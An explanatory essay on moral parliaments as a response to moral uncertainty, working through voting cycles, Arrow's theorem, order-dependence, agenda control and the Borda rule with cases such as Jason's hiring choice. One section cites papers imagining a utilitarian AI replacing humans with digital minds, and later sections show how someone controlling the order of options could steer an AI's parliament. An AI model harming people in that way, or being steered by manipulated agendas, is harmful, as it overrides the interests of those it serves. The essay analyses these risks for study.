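# Voting cycles, order-dependent choices and money pumps in moral parliaments

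## What a moral parliament is and how it decides

A moral parliament is a method for deciding what to do without knowing which moral theory is correct. The person deciding imagines an assembly where every theory she finds plausible has delegates, and theories she thinks are more probable have more of them. The delegates bargain and vote, and she does what they decide. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published the idea in 2009, and several writers on AI safety have since suggested building such an assembly into AI systems.

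### Uncertainty about morality itself

A moral parliament is a method for dealing with moral uncertainty. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) gives the example of Alice, who has £20 and could spend it on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice may know everything about the nets and still not know whether she has to give the money away, because she does not know how much she owes to distant strangers.

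An agent's credence in a moral theory is the probability she assigns to that theory being correct. An option's choiceworthiness, on a given theory, is how strongly the theory favours it. Some theories only rank options from best to worst, while others also specify how much better one option is than another.

Elizabeth Harman and some other philosophers deny that there is a problem to solve, because they hold that what a person ought to do depends on the true moral principles and not on her beliefs about them. MacAskill and his co-authors answer with cases like Jane's. Jane can order foie gras or a vegetarian risotto and would enjoy them equally. She thinks it most likely that animal welfare has no moral value, but she is not sure. The risotto is better on one of her views and worse on none, so it is hard to see how she could justify ordering the foie gras.

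### Kira's dinner and three simpler rules

Most cases are harder than Jane's because the theories conflict. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the example of Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least. She divides her credence among four views. On Human Welfare, only people's welfare counts. On Vertebrate Welfare, pigs count too, but clams hardly count. On Animal Welfare, all animals count. No Pork flatly prohibits eating pork.

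| Theory | Credence | Pork pie | Linguine with clams | Lentil curry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human Welfare | 40% | permissible | impermissible | impermissible |
| Vertebrate Welfare | 30% | impermissible | permissible | impermissible |
| Animal Welfare | 10% | impermissible | impermissible | permissible |
| No Pork | 20% | impermissible | permissible | permissible |

Under the simplest rule, My Favourite Theory, an agent follows whichever theory she has the highest credence in. Kira would eat the pork pie, although she is 60% sure that doing so is wrong. The rule's verdict also depends on how theories are divided. Suppose someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism and 10% in egoism, and then notices that utilitarianism comes in ten varieties that she finds equally plausible. Each variety now has 9%, so egoism becomes her favourite theory and under the rule she must act as an egoist.

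My Favourite Option avoids the counting problem. Under this rule the agent adds up credence across theories and picks the option most likely to be permissible. For Kira that is the linguine, with 50% against 40% for the pie and 30% for the curry. But the rule doesn't account for how wrong a wrong option would be. MacAskill and colleagues describe a choice in which the agent's credence is evenly split on whether the welfare of chimpanzees matters. Option A is fine if it does not matter and extremely wrong if it does, option C is the reverse, and option B is slightly wrong either way. Most people would pick B as the safe choice. An agent following My Favourite Theory or My Favourite Option could never pick it, because B is certain to be wrong.

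Maximising expected choiceworthiness takes the size of the wrong into account. For each option, the agent multiplies its choiceworthiness on each theory by her credence in that theory, adds up the results, and picks the option with the highest total:

EC(A) = c₁ × CW₁(A) + c₂ × CW₂(A) + …

If "slightly wrong" is −1 in the chimpanzee case and "extremely wrong" is −100, options A and C both come to −50 and option B to −1. Kira would probably choose the curry, since the other dishes might be seriously wrong and the curry's only drawback is that she would enjoy it less. MacAskill and colleagues defend this rule as the default, arguing that it treats moral uncertainty the same way standard decision theory treats uncertainty about facts.

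### What the parliament was meant to fix

The sum in the chimpanzee case works only if −100 on one view measures the same amount of wrongness as −100 on the other. This requires an exchange rate between the theories, a fixed ratio for comparing differences in choiceworthiness on one with differences on the other. Often nobody knows what the rate should be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives the example of an agent who can kill one person to save five, and who is evenly split between utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing the innocent. To take an average, she must say whether four net deaths are worse under utilitarianism than one breach of the ban is under the absolute view, and it is not obvious that this question has an answer.

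Where an exchange rate does exist, a second problem is fanaticism, in which a theory with very low credence controls the decision because the stakes on that theory are enormous. Newberry and Ord imagine a theory on which killing any animal, even the smallest insect and even by accident, is as bad as killing a human. If that theory has a credence of one in a thousand, a car journey that kills a thousand insects counts as much in the sum as one human death.

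A parliament is supposed to avoid both problems by fixing each theory's power in advance. The insect theory gets one delegate in a thousand, however terrible car journeys are by its standards. Its delegate can use all her influence on cars and give way on everything else, but she cannot gain more by claiming higher stakes on every issue. Each delegate needs to know only which issues matter most under her own theory, so nobody has to compare how strongly she objects with how strongly others do. The counting problem also goes away, because 90 utilitarian delegates who agree on a question cast 90 votes whether they belong to one party or ten.

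### From Bostrom's sketch to a procedure

In a short blog post, *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) presented the parliament as the best approach he and Toby Ord had found so far. He called it a kind of metaphor, somewhat under-determined, and said they did not think it was literally correct. His example was a person with 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the total happiness in the world. The egoist delegates get their way on most issues, and the utilitarians give up their influence on those issues in exchange for influence on the few they care about most. The person might then live selfishly except for donating part of her income to research on existential risk.

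Newberry and Ord first formalized the proposal twelve years later. They take the options and the agent's credences as given, as decision theorists usually do. In the simplest case, the parliament has a hundred delegates, one for each percentage point of credence, so Kira's has 40 for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork. A larger parliament can represent credences that include fractions of a percent.

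Next the delegates negotiate. They may trade a vote on one motion for a vote on another, propose a new option, or agree to back a compromise. Then each delegate votes for one option. The option with the most votes wins, but the delegates mistakenly believe that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes.

Delegates are led to expect a lottery so that large parties have a reason to bargain. Suppose two blocs of 51 and 49 delegates each value their own favourite option at 100, the other bloc's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 90. In an ordinary majority vote, the larger bloc would win outright and have no reason to negotiate. If both blocs expect a lottery, voting for their own favourites has an expected value of only 51 for the larger bloc and 49 for the smaller, so both do better by agreeing on the compromise. All 100 delegates then vote for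 it, and it wins. A real lottery would give them the same reason to compromise, but it would sometimes pick an option that almost every delegate had opposed. Choosing the option with the most votes is meant to remove that risk.

This does not remove the problem entirely. Suppose 12 delegates favour option X, which the other 88 consider dreadful. The 88 fall into eight groups of 11, each with its own favourite, but they care little which of the eight wins. As long as they believe a lottery will decide the outcome, they see no point in uniting behind one option, because X has a 12% chance however they arrange their own votes. But the option with the most votes actually wins, so X wins with 12 votes to 11 for each of the others. The 88 might have persuaded X's supporters to accept a compromise during the negotiation, but the procedure does not guarantee that they can.

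Newberry and Ord also credit the parliament with finding compromises that maximising expected choiceworthiness misses. Suppose one theory scores options A, B and C at 10, 1 and 5, and another scores them at 1, 10 and 5. Whatever the credences and the exchange rate between the theories, A or B has a higher weighted total than C, so maximising expected choiceworthiness never chooses C. The two methods do differ in principle, but Newberry and Ord's lottery narrows the difference. Two equal blocs that expect a coin toss between A and B each value the toss at 5.5, so they would reject C at 5 unless they disliked risk. If C were worth 6 to each bloc, both would accept it, but maximising expected choiceworthiness would also choose it, provided the two theories carried roughly equal weight.

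What counts as one decision is left largely to common sense. A parliament could decide about a single dinner, about dinners in general, or about a whole life at once. Newberry and Ord would convene it for choices with well-defined options and non-trivial moral stakes. The scope matters because it determines what the delegates can trade with each other.

Newberry and Ord think Kira's parliament would most plausibly settle on the lentil curry, since 60 delegates firmly oppose the pie, the 10 from Animal Welfare object just as strongly to the linguine, and nobody strongly objects to the curry. They add that the example has too little detail for a formal verdict. The curry looks doubtful as an outcome if dinner is the only thing on the agenda, because the Human Welfare delegates rank it last and the Vertebrate Welfare delegates prefer the linguine. The Animal Welfare delegates, who want the curry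 most, can offer either party only votes on some other question.

### Why some authors want one inside an AI system

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) argues for giving AI systems a moral parliament because relying on a single moral theory could be dangerous. A powerful utilitarian AI might conclude that humans use too many resources and replace them with digital minds, while a Kantian AI might refrain from killing people but not care whether they live well. The paper imagines a simulated parliament with 40% utilitarian delegates, 30% Kantian and 30% from virtue ethics. The utilitarians agree not to replace humanity, and in return the Kantians accept that the AI will maximise human wellbeing. People fare better under this bargain than they would under either group alone. The paper claims only that such a parliament would probably make catastrophe less likely.

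Other authors stress practical advantages. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) suggests that a system with several moral views would be harder to game than one with a single view, that it could ask people for help when a component was unsure, and that it might restrain a rogue AI agent faster than a human could. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) presents a parliament as attractive because reasonable people disagree about morality and a parliament could represent them all.

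*Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) treats credences mainly as the proportions of people who endorse each theory, which is convenient for aligning an AI system with a divided society. The arithmetic is the same as when credences are one agent's probabilities, but outvoted citizens may have a complaint that doesn't arise when the votes represent only one agent's uncertainty.

### A family of procedures

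Newberry and Ord describe the moral parliament as a family of possible solutions, and three simpler rules can each be described as a kind of parliament. My Favourite Theory is a parliament in which the largest party has absolute power. My Favourite Option is a parliament that uses approval voting, where each delegate votes for every option she finds acceptable, and that forbids deals and tactical voting. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is a parliament whose delegates give each option a score, with deals and tactical voting also forbidden.

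So what a moral parliament chooses depends largely on its voting rule. If Kira's delegates vote for their favourites without bargaining, the 20 from No Pork, who find the linguine and the curry equally acceptable, decide the outcome. The linguine wins with 50 votes if they back it, but if they back the curry, the pork pie wins with 40 votes to 30 each for the other two dishes, and Kira eats a meal that 60 of her 100 delegates consider wrong. In a direct vote between the linguine and the curry, the linguine wins by 70 to 10, with the No Pork delegates abstaining.

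The choice of rule also affects whether decisions made at different times are consistent. Newberry and Ord concede that majorities in a moral parliament can favour A over B, B over C and C over A, which they call a major theoretical defect. An AI system that made thousands of decisions a day, some in an order chosen by other people, would have many chances to run into such cycles. Can an agent governed by a moral parliament make inconsistent choices? If so, could someone exploit this to lead the agent, one approved step at a time, to a result that every one of its theories ranks below another result it could have had?

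## How majorities among ethical theories form a cycle, and why order then decides

An agent governed by a moral parliament can make inconsistent choices with as few as three theories and three options. MacAskill and colleagues describe Jason, a manager at a large sales company who has to hire one of three applicants. Applicant A is a single mother with no other prospect of work. Applicant B is a recent graduate from a privileged background with a strong CV. Applicant C is a young black man from a poor background who has other job options. B is the most qualified, followed by C and then A, but Jason isn't sure that only qualifications matter. He divides his credence among three views.

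| Theory | Credence | Ranking | Ground for the ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtue theory | 30% | A, B, C | Hiring the single mother is compassionate; hiring purely as positive discrimination is disrespectful |
| Non-consequentialism | 30% | B, C, A | Jason should go by qualifications |
| Consequentialism | 40% | C, A, B | Jason should do what benefits society most |

Suppose Jason's parliament has a hundred delegates who vote on the applicants two at a time, without making deals. A beats B by 70 to 30, with the votes of the 30 virtue delegates and the 40 consequentialists. B beats C by 60 to 40, with the votes of the virtue delegates and the 30 non-consequentialists. C beats A by 70 to 30, with the votes of the non-consequentialists and the consequentialists.

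So the parliament prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, which is a majority cycle. Whoever is hired, a majority of delegates would have preferred one of the others.

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and political thinker, described such cycles in 1785. Preferences are transitive when preferring A to B and B to C means also preferring A to C. Condorcet's paradox, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* explains, is that majority preferences can be intransitive even when every voter's preferences are transitive. This happens in Jason's parliament, where the majority preferences form a cycle although each theory's preferences are transitive. Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, traces such puzzles to the habit of talking about "the majority" as if it were one group. In Jason's parliament, a different coalition wins each of the three votes,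 and no theory belongs to all three coalitions.

Newberry and Ord illustrate the same defect with three equally probable theories, so that every vote is two to one. They add that My Favourite Option has this defect too. When there are only two options, the one most likely to be permissible is the one ranked higher by theories with more total credence, so My Favourite Option reproduces the majority vote.

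Another way of comparing pairs would not remove the problem. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can meet five conditions at once. The method must accept any set of rankings, produce a transitive result, respect unanimous preferences, decide between two options only by how the voters rank those two, and give no single voter control over every outcome. Livson and Prokopenko (2025), in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, point out that pairwise majority voting meets all of these except transitivity. They also prove that any method meeting the other four will, for some set of rankings, produce a cycle that includes every available option. My Favourite Theory avoids cycles only because it gives one theory complete control.

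### When a cycle can form

If one theory holds more than half the credence and ranks the options without ties, no cycle can form. That theory wins every vote, so the parliament's ranking is the same as its own. (If it were indifferent between all the options, the other theories would decide, and they could produce a cycle.)

If there are three theories and each has less than half the credence, any two of them can outvote the third. If none of them has ties, a cycle over three options A, B and C forms exactly when their rankings are rotations of one another, meaning that moving the first option in one ranking to the end gives the next ranking. For A to beat B, B to beat C and C to beat A, each result needs the support of at least two theories, which makes at least six instances of support. But a theory with a transitive ranking can support at most two of the three results, because ranking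 A over B and B over C means ranking A over C. So each theory supports exactly two results and opposes one, and no two theories oppose the same one. The only rankings that fit are A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A cycle in the other direction requires the reverse of these rankings.

The cycle therefore depends very little on the exact credences. If Jason had 49% credence in virtue theory, 49% in non-consequentialism and 2% in consequentialism, consequentialism would have only two delegates in a hundred. The cycle would still occur, because A would beat B by 51 to 49, B would beat C by 98 to 2, and C would beat A by 51 to 49.

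With more than three theories, a simple test for cycles still works for any three options. A delegate who ranks them A, B, C disagrees about every pair with a delegate who ranks them C, B, A, so removing both leaves the margin of every pairwise vote unchanged. After all such opposites are removed, at most three of the six possible rankings remain. The majorities form a cycle exactly when three rankings remain, they are rotations of one another, and each has fewer delegates than the other two combined.

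Suppose Jason moves 15 points of credence from consequentialism to a fourth view that ranks the applicants B, A, C, the opposite of the consequentialist ranking. The fourth view's 15 delegates cancel out 15 consequentialist delegates, which leaves 10 consequentialists and 30 delegates for each of the other two views, and the cycle remains. If he moves 25 points instead, B beats A by 55 to 45 and C by 85 to 15, so there is no longer a cycle.

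### Rankings with a single peak

The structure of some decisions rules out cycles. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Julia, a judge who is very confident that the defendant in a murder case is innocent. If she acquits him, a crowd outside will riot and kill several people. She can convict, order a retrial or acquit. She has 35% credence in a form of utilitarianism that prefers conviction, then a retrial, then acquittal. She has 34% credence in common-sense morality, which prefers a retrial, then acquittal, then conviction, and 31% in a deontological theory that prefers acquittal, then a retrial, then conviction. The retrial beats conviction by 65 to 35 and acquittal by 69 to 31.

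Julia's options run along a line from harsh to lenient. Each theory has a favourite option and likes the others less the further they are from it, which makes its ranking single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majorities cannot cycle when all the rankings are single-peaked along the same line, and that with an odd number of voters the median voter's favourite beats every other option. When the delegates in Julia's parliament are ordered from harsh to lenient, the middle ones are among the 34 who favour a retrial.

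Jason's three applicants cannot be placed on such a line. Each applicant comes last on one of his theories, so whichever one is in the middle, one of the theories ranks both ends above the middle.

Even options that differ only in degree can fail the test. Suppose a doctor can tell a patient nothing, half the truth or the whole truth. A theory that aims to spare the patient distress might rank the options in that order. A theory that balances distress against the value of information might prefer half the truth, then the whole truth, then nothing. A theory that condemns deception might prefer the whole truth, then nothing, then half the truth, because half the truth misleads. These rankings are rotations of one another, so the delegates' majority votes will cycle unless one theory has at least half the credence.

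Amartya Sen, another economist, found a weaker condition that also guarantees transitive majorities. Among any three options, there must be one that no voter ranks first, one that no voter ranks second, or one that no voter ranks last. Julia's parliament meets this condition because no theory ranks the retrial last. Jason's doesn't, because every applicant comes first on one theory, second on another and last on the third.

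Discussion may help people avoid voting cycles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports evidence from deliberative polls, which question participants before and after group discussion, that is consistent with discussion making preferences more single-peaked. A moral parliament can't rely on this effect if its delegates vote according to fixed theories. Its debates might change Jason's credences, but not how virtue theory ranks the three applicants.

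### Demanding more than a bare majority

Another way to prevent cycles is to let one option beat another only with a supermajority. A threshold of more than two thirds rules out cycles among three options. Each theory can support at most two of the three results in a cycle, so the three winning shares add up to at most 200% and cannot all exceed 66.7%. The necessary threshold rises with the number of options. MacIver (2017) explains in a blog post that N options require a threshold of 1 − 1/N, which is 90% for ten options. No fixed threshold short of unanimity therefore rules out cycles however many options there are.

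A supermajority threshold often leaves the parliament without a verdict. With a threshold of more than two thirds, Jason's parliament still prefers C to A and A to B, each by 70 to 30, but B's 60 votes against C no longer count as a win. This removes the cycle, but the parliament now has no verdict between B and C, even though it prefers C to A and A to B. To choose between them, it would need a further rule. Legislatures usually keep the status quo when a proposal falls short, and Miller notes that supermajority rules favour the status quo for this reason. An agent who did the same would favour whatever she had already chosen, even if none of her moral theories gave that fact any weight.

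A much lower threshold seems sufficient in one mathematical model. *The Probability of Condorcet Cycles and Super-Majority Rules* (Balasko and Crès, 1997) treats every possible division of the voters among the rankings as equally likely, and finds that cycles become rare once the threshold exceeds about 53%. *Probabilities of preferences and cycles with super majority rules* (Tovey, 1997) shows that as the number of options grows, cycles become rare for any threshold above one half, but "for the disappointing reason that preferences are rare". With many options, nearly every pairwise vote in the model is close to a tie, so few options beat any other by enough to meet the threshold. A parliament with three or four large blocs is unlikely to produce such even votes. The narrowest win in Jason's parliament is 60 to 40, so a 53% threshold would leave his cycle intact.

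### How often majorities cycle

MacAskill and colleagues write that often no option beats all the others, but they don't estimate how often. The standard calculation assumes that each voter is equally likely to have any ranking, independently of the others. For three voters and three options, there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations of rankings. A cycle occurs in 12 of these, where the voters hold the three different rotations of one ranking (such as ABC, BCA and CAB), so the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18.

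The chance of a cycle rises with the number of voters and levels off at about 8.8%. It would be 25% if the three pairwise votes were independent coin tosses, since two of the eight possible combinations of results are cycles. The chance is lower because a voter who ranks A over B will rank B over C only one time in three. Cycles become more likely with more options. In simulations with 25 voters, the share of cases in which no option beat all the others rose from 8.4% with three options to 47.5% with ten.

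These figures are close to a worst case. Actual voters' rankings follow patterns, and even small patterns can make cycles much rarer, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. An analysis of ballots from Britain's Electoral Reform Society found cycles in 0.7% of 883 three-candidate contests with 350 to 1,957 voters each. A database of 189 ranked-ballot elections in the United States from 2004 to 2022 contains one cycle, in a Minneapolis council race. Cycles are more common in small groups. Andrew Myers, who runs an online voting service, found them in 17% of non-political polls with at least ten votes, but in only 1.2% of those with at least 300. A review of 265 elections of all sizes found 25 cycles, or 9.4%, but this may be too high because researchers are more likely to report elections with cycles.

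We can't infer how often moral theories form cycles from either the calculation or the election record. The low rates come mostly from large electorates, where individual voters' peculiarities tend to cancel out. Delegates for the same theory all vote the same way, so even a moral parliament with a hundred delegates has only as many independent rankings as it has theories, which makes it more like a small committee. If three theories each have less than half the credence, random rankings would produce a cycle with a probability of exactly 1 in 18, whatever the credences.

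But moral theories don't rank options at random. Most agree that gratuitous cruelty is worse than kindness, and such agreement makes cycles rarer. However, an agent has most reason to consult her parliament when the theories disagree, so the decisions that reach it are not typical. Political candidates also often compete along a left–right scale, which favours single-peaked rankings, whereas moral options come from circumstances, or from someone who may have picked them because they produce a cycle.

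Some cycles in politics also have causes that an honest moral parliament lacks. Bochsler (2010) studied a majority cycle in Bern, where a single issue dominated voters' sincere preferences, which should have made their rankings single-peaked. He concluded that strategic voting had probably caused the cycle. Jason knows how each of his theories ranks the applicants, so he can require its delegates to vote according to that ranking.

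The rate also matters more for an agent that makes many decisions. At the Electoral Reform Society's 0.7%, a thousand three-way choices would include about seven cycles.

### Why the order of votes decides the result

Newberry and Ord's delegates vote on all the options at once, but in practice an agent often meets her options one at a time. Jason might interview two applicants on Monday, keep the one his parliament prefers, and compare that person with a third on Wednesday. Many English-speaking legislatures handle amendments similarly, voting between two versions of a bill and then between the winner and the next version.

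If Jason sees A and B first, A wins by 70 to 30 and then loses to C by 70 to 30, so he hires C. If he sees B and C first, B wins by 60 to 40 and loses to A by 70 to 30, so he hires A. If he sees C and A first, C wins by 70 to 30 and loses to B by 60 to 40, so he hires B. The applicant who arrives last gets the job every time. In a cycle of three, each option beats one of the others and loses to the remaining one, so the winner of the first vote has already beaten the only option it can beat and must lose to the third.

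Jason's credences, his theories and the applicants are the same in all three cases. Only the order of the interviews differs, and that order is not morally relevant under any of his theories.

Plott (1973), in *Path Independence, Rationality, and Social Choice*, studied the requirement that this procedure violates. A method of choice is path independent if dividing the options into groups, choosing from each group and then choosing among the winners always gives the same result as choosing from all the options together. For any two groups of options S and T:

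choice(S ∪ T) = choice(choice(S) ∪ choice(T))

where S ∪ T contains every option in either group. Take S to be A and B, and T to be C alone. The right-hand side then gives C, so a path-independent parliament would have to choose C from the full set. Dividing the applicants into B and C on one side and A on the other gives A, and the remaining division gives B. Whatever Jason's parliament chooses from all three together, at least two of these equations are false.

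If one option beats all the others, it wins a series of pairwise votes wherever it enters. Under some other sequential procedures, the order can still matter. Many parliaments in continental Europe consider proposals one by one and adopt the first that wins a majority. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) points out that, when voters are sincere, an option that beats all the others is certain to win only if it is one of the last two considered. Suppose Julia's delegates accept a proposal only when they prefer it to everything still to come. If the retrial comes up first, only 34 of them accept it. The parliament then chooses between conviction and acquittal, and acquittal wins by 65 to 35, although 69 delegates prefer a retrial to acquittal. If the retrial comes second or third, it wins. Julia's theories produce no cycle, so this dependence on order comes entirely from the procedure.

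If voters are sincere, someone who controls the order can exploit either procedure without much computing power. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* gives efficient algorithms for this case that find an order in which a chosen option wins, if one exists.

### Delegates who look ahead

Jason's delegates might do better if they considered where each vote would lead. Suppose they know one another's rankings and know that A will face B, with the winner facing C. C would beat A but lose to B, so the first vote is in effect a choice between C and B, which B wins by 60 to 40. The virtue delegates rank A first, but they vote against A because supporting it would lead to C, their last choice. Jason hires B instead of C.

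The same reasoning changes the result in the other two orders as well.

| Order of votes | Result if delegates consider only the current pair | Result if delegates look ahead |
|---|---|---|
| A against B, then the winner against C | C | B |
| B against C, then the winner against A | A | C |
| C against A, then the winner against B | B | A |

Looking ahead changes who wins in each order, but every applicant still wins in one of them. The delegates can look ahead only if they know what is coming. If Jason doesn't expect a third applicant, the latecomer wins as before.

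Voters' foresight restrains an agenda-setter who must announce the whole order in advance, but it restrains her less if she can choose each proposal after seeing the last result. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity*, analysed a legislature in which a chair proposes one policy at a time against the current one, over a fixed number of rounds. The voters look ahead, and the chair cannot commit to later proposals. If every policy except her favourite has an alternative that both she and a majority prefer, then with enough rounds she always gets her favourite, whatever the starting point.

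Jason's parliament can meet that condition. Suppose Jason has provisionally chosen C, and a recruiter who ranks the applicants A, B, C can make two proposals. She first proposes B. The delegates see that if they refuse, she will propose B again in the last round, and B will beat C. If they accept, she will propose A, and A will beat B. Their vote therefore decides whether Jason hires B or A, and because 70 of them prefer A, they accept the proposal by 70 to 30. Jason ends up hiring A, even though 70 of his delegates preferred C to A.

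The recruiter's own ranking matters. If she ranked the applicants A, C, B, she would leave C in place in the last round, because only B could beat C and she would prefer C to B. Knowing this, the delegates could refuse B in the first round to keep C, since accepting B would lead to A.

Ali and colleagues also give an example with four policies in a cycle. If the chair has to fix the order in advance, voters who look ahead limit her to her second choice. If she can adapt her proposals as voting proceeds, she gets her first choice in three rounds, and a majority approves every step. In their three-voter version, all three voters prefer the starting policy to the final one.

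## Voting rules that always name a winner, and how the menu changes their verdict

The order of the interviews mattered because Jason compared two applicants at a time. He could instead wait until everyone has applied and use a rule that combines the theories' rankings of all three applicants into one ranking. The order of arrival would then not matter. But under most such rules, how two applicants rank against each other can depend on who else applied, and the rules that avoid this have other drawbacks.

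### Arrow's theorem with theories as voters

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states Arrow's theorem for individuals and their preferences, but the proof uses nothing about the individuals except their rankings. Moral theories can replace the individuals, so a moral parliament has to give up at least one of Arrow's five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires of a moral parliament | A method that gives it up |
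|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The method works for any rankings the theories might give | Majority voting that accepts only single-peaked rankings, like those in Julia's court case |
| Ordering | The result ranks all the options, with no cycles | Pairwise majority voting |
| Pareto principle | If every theory ranks X above Y, so does the parliament | A fixed ranking that ignores the theories |
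| Non-dictatorship | No single theory settles every comparison regardless of the others | My Favourite Theory |
| Independence | The verdict on X and Y depends only on how each theory ranks X against Y | The Borda rule |

Unequal credences don't help, because none of the conditions requires a method to treat theories equally. Maskin (2024) notes in *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition* that virtually every voting rule in use accepts all rankings, respects unanimity and has no dictator. If such a rule also avoids cycles, it must violate independence.

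The theorem covers methods that use only rankings, and some moral theories may offer nothing more. MacAskill and colleagues suggest Kant's ethics as an example. Under this theory, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but they doubt it makes sense to ask which gap is larger.

### Two rules that choose applicant C

The Simpson–Kramer method picks the option whose heaviest defeat in pairwise votes is smallest. It is a Condorcet method, since an option that beats all the others has no defeats. The Borda rule scores an option on each theory by the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it, then weights each score by the credence in that theory.

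| Applicant | Wins | Loses | Margin of worst defeat | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | against B, 70 to 30 | to C, 70 to 30 | 40 | 0 |
| B | against C, 60 to 40 | to A, 70 to 30 | 40 | −0.2 |
| C | against A, 70 to 30 | to B, 60 to 40 | 20 | +0.2 |

Virtue theory ranks both other applicants above C, non-consequentialism ranks one above and one below, and consequentialism ranks both below. C's Borda score is therefore 0.3 × (−2) + 0.3 × 0 + 0.4 × 2 = 0.2. Adding the margins gives the same result, because C wins one vote by 40 delegates and loses the other by 20, a net 20 out of 100, or 0.2.

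The two rules often disagree. MacAskill and colleagues imagine a tennis tournament in which one player wins every match in a final-set tiebreak, while another loses to her by two points and beats everyone else in straight sets. A Condorcet method picks the first player and the Borda rule picks the second. They see some merit in each choice. In Jason's case, they think C is clearly right, because the three rankings are rotations of one another and the one with the most credence should prevail.

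Now suppose that applicant A, whom Jason wasn't going to hire, withdraws just before he makes his offer. His credences and each theory's view of B and C stay the same. But with two applicants left, B beats C by 60 to 40, and both rules select B.

This violates contraction consistency, the requirement that removing options that were not chosen leaves the choice unchanged. Any rule that always names one winner and follows the majority when only two options remain would violate it here. Whichever of the three applicants the rule chose, a majority would prefer one of the other two. If the remaining applicant then withdrew, the choice would switch to the one the majority prefers.

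### Two conditions with one name

Writers use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for both contraction consistency and Arrow's independence condition, but a rule can violate either one without violating the other. Contraction consistency applies when the menu changes and the theories' rankings stay the same, whereas Arrow's condition applies when the rankings change and the menu stays the same.

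Suppose Jason calculates Borda scores for all three applicants and keeps those scores if someone withdraws. He then hires C whether or not A withdraws, so his choices satisfy contraction consistency. But suppose consequentialism had ranked the applicants C, B, A instead of C, A, B. The scores would be −0.8 for A, +0.6 for B and +0.2 for C. Every theory would still rank B and C in the same order as before, but Jason would hire B instead of C, which violates Arrow's condition.

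Conversely, a rule can satisfy Arrow's condition but violate contraction consistency. Suppose theories can give only the three rankings in Jason's parliament. Maskin shows that the Borda rule then places A above B exactly when more than two thirds of the delegates prefer A to B. The same threshold applies to B over C and to C over A. Each verdict therefore depends only on the vote between those two applicants, as Arrow's condition requires. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the rule has to handle only three rankings. Since 70 delegates prefer C to A and 70 prefer A to B, but only 60 prefer B to C, the rule ranks the applicants C, A, B. If A withdraws, the threshold for B over C falls from two thirds to one half, so B wins and the rule violates contraction consistency.

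### Duplicates and inferior copies

Adding options can also change the Borda rule's verdict, even when they offer nothing new. MacAskill and colleagues discuss a case from the philosopher Graham Oddie. Sophie sees a runaway train heading for five workers. She can do nothing, flick a switch that sends the train towards one other worker, or push a large man onto the track, which will kill him but stop the train. She has 40% credence in utilitarianism, which prefers flicking, then pushing, then doing nothing. She has 30% in a simple Kantian theory, which prefers doing nothing and considers the other two equally bad, and 30% in a sophisticated Kantian theory, which prefers doing nothing, then flicking, then pushing.

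Under the Borda rule, Sophie should flick the switch. But suppose she notices that she can flick it left or right, with the same effect.

| Option | Score with one way to flick | Score with two ways to flick | Score with sizes, in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.13 |
| Flick the switch | 0.5 | 0.5 for each way | 0.17 |
| Push the man | −0.9 | −1.6 | −0.30 |

Doing nothing now wins. With the duplicate added, the two Kantian theories, with 60% of the credence, rank one more option below doing nothing, while utilitarianism, with 40%, ranks one more above it. Flicking gains nothing, since every theory ranks the two ways of flicking equally.

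As a remedy, MacAskill and colleagues propose giving each option a size, with the sizes adding up to 1. Mathematicians call this assignment a measure. An option's score on a theory becomes the total size of the options below it minus the total size of those above it. If Sophie's three options each have size 1/3, the two ways of flicking share 1/3 between them, so the scores stay the same however finely she divides that option. The Borda rule can then also handle infinitely many options, because their sizes can still add up to 1.

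A Condorcet method needs no such repair in Sophie's case, because doing nothing beats each alternative by 60 to 40, whether there is one way to flick or two. The original Borda result goes against the first choice of 60 of her 100 delegates, who rank doing nothing first.

Inferior copies are harder to deal with than exact duplicates. Nehring (2018), in *Ordinally Efficient and Reliable Social Choice*, calls the Borda rule "highly and implausibly sensitive" to minor variants and to options that everyone agrees are worse than some other option. Suppose B's twin also applies to Jason, and every theory ranks the twin immediately below B. The scores become 0.4 for A, 0.8 for B, 0 for C and −1.2 for the twin, so B gets the job. If A's twin applies instead and is ranked immediately below A, A wins with 1.0 to C's 0.6. A recruiter could therefore secure the job for A or B by adding a twin whom no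 theory would hire. The Simpson–Kramer method picks C in both cases.

Giving options sizes doesn't fully solve this problem. If B and the twin split B's third equally, B still beats C, by 0.10 to 0.07, because B now gets credit under every theory for being better than the twin. C wins only if the twin gets less than 40% of that third.

### When more credence makes a theory worse off

MacAskill and colleagues nevertheless prefer the Borda rule to every Condorcet method because of a requirement they call Updating Consistency. Suppose a theory ranks X above Y, and the parliament does too. If the agent becomes more confident in that theory and reduces her other credences in proportion, the parliament must still rank X above Y. In the interview *Will MacAskill on normative uncertainty*, MacAskill calls this the key reason for thinking the Borda rule is better than any other voting system.

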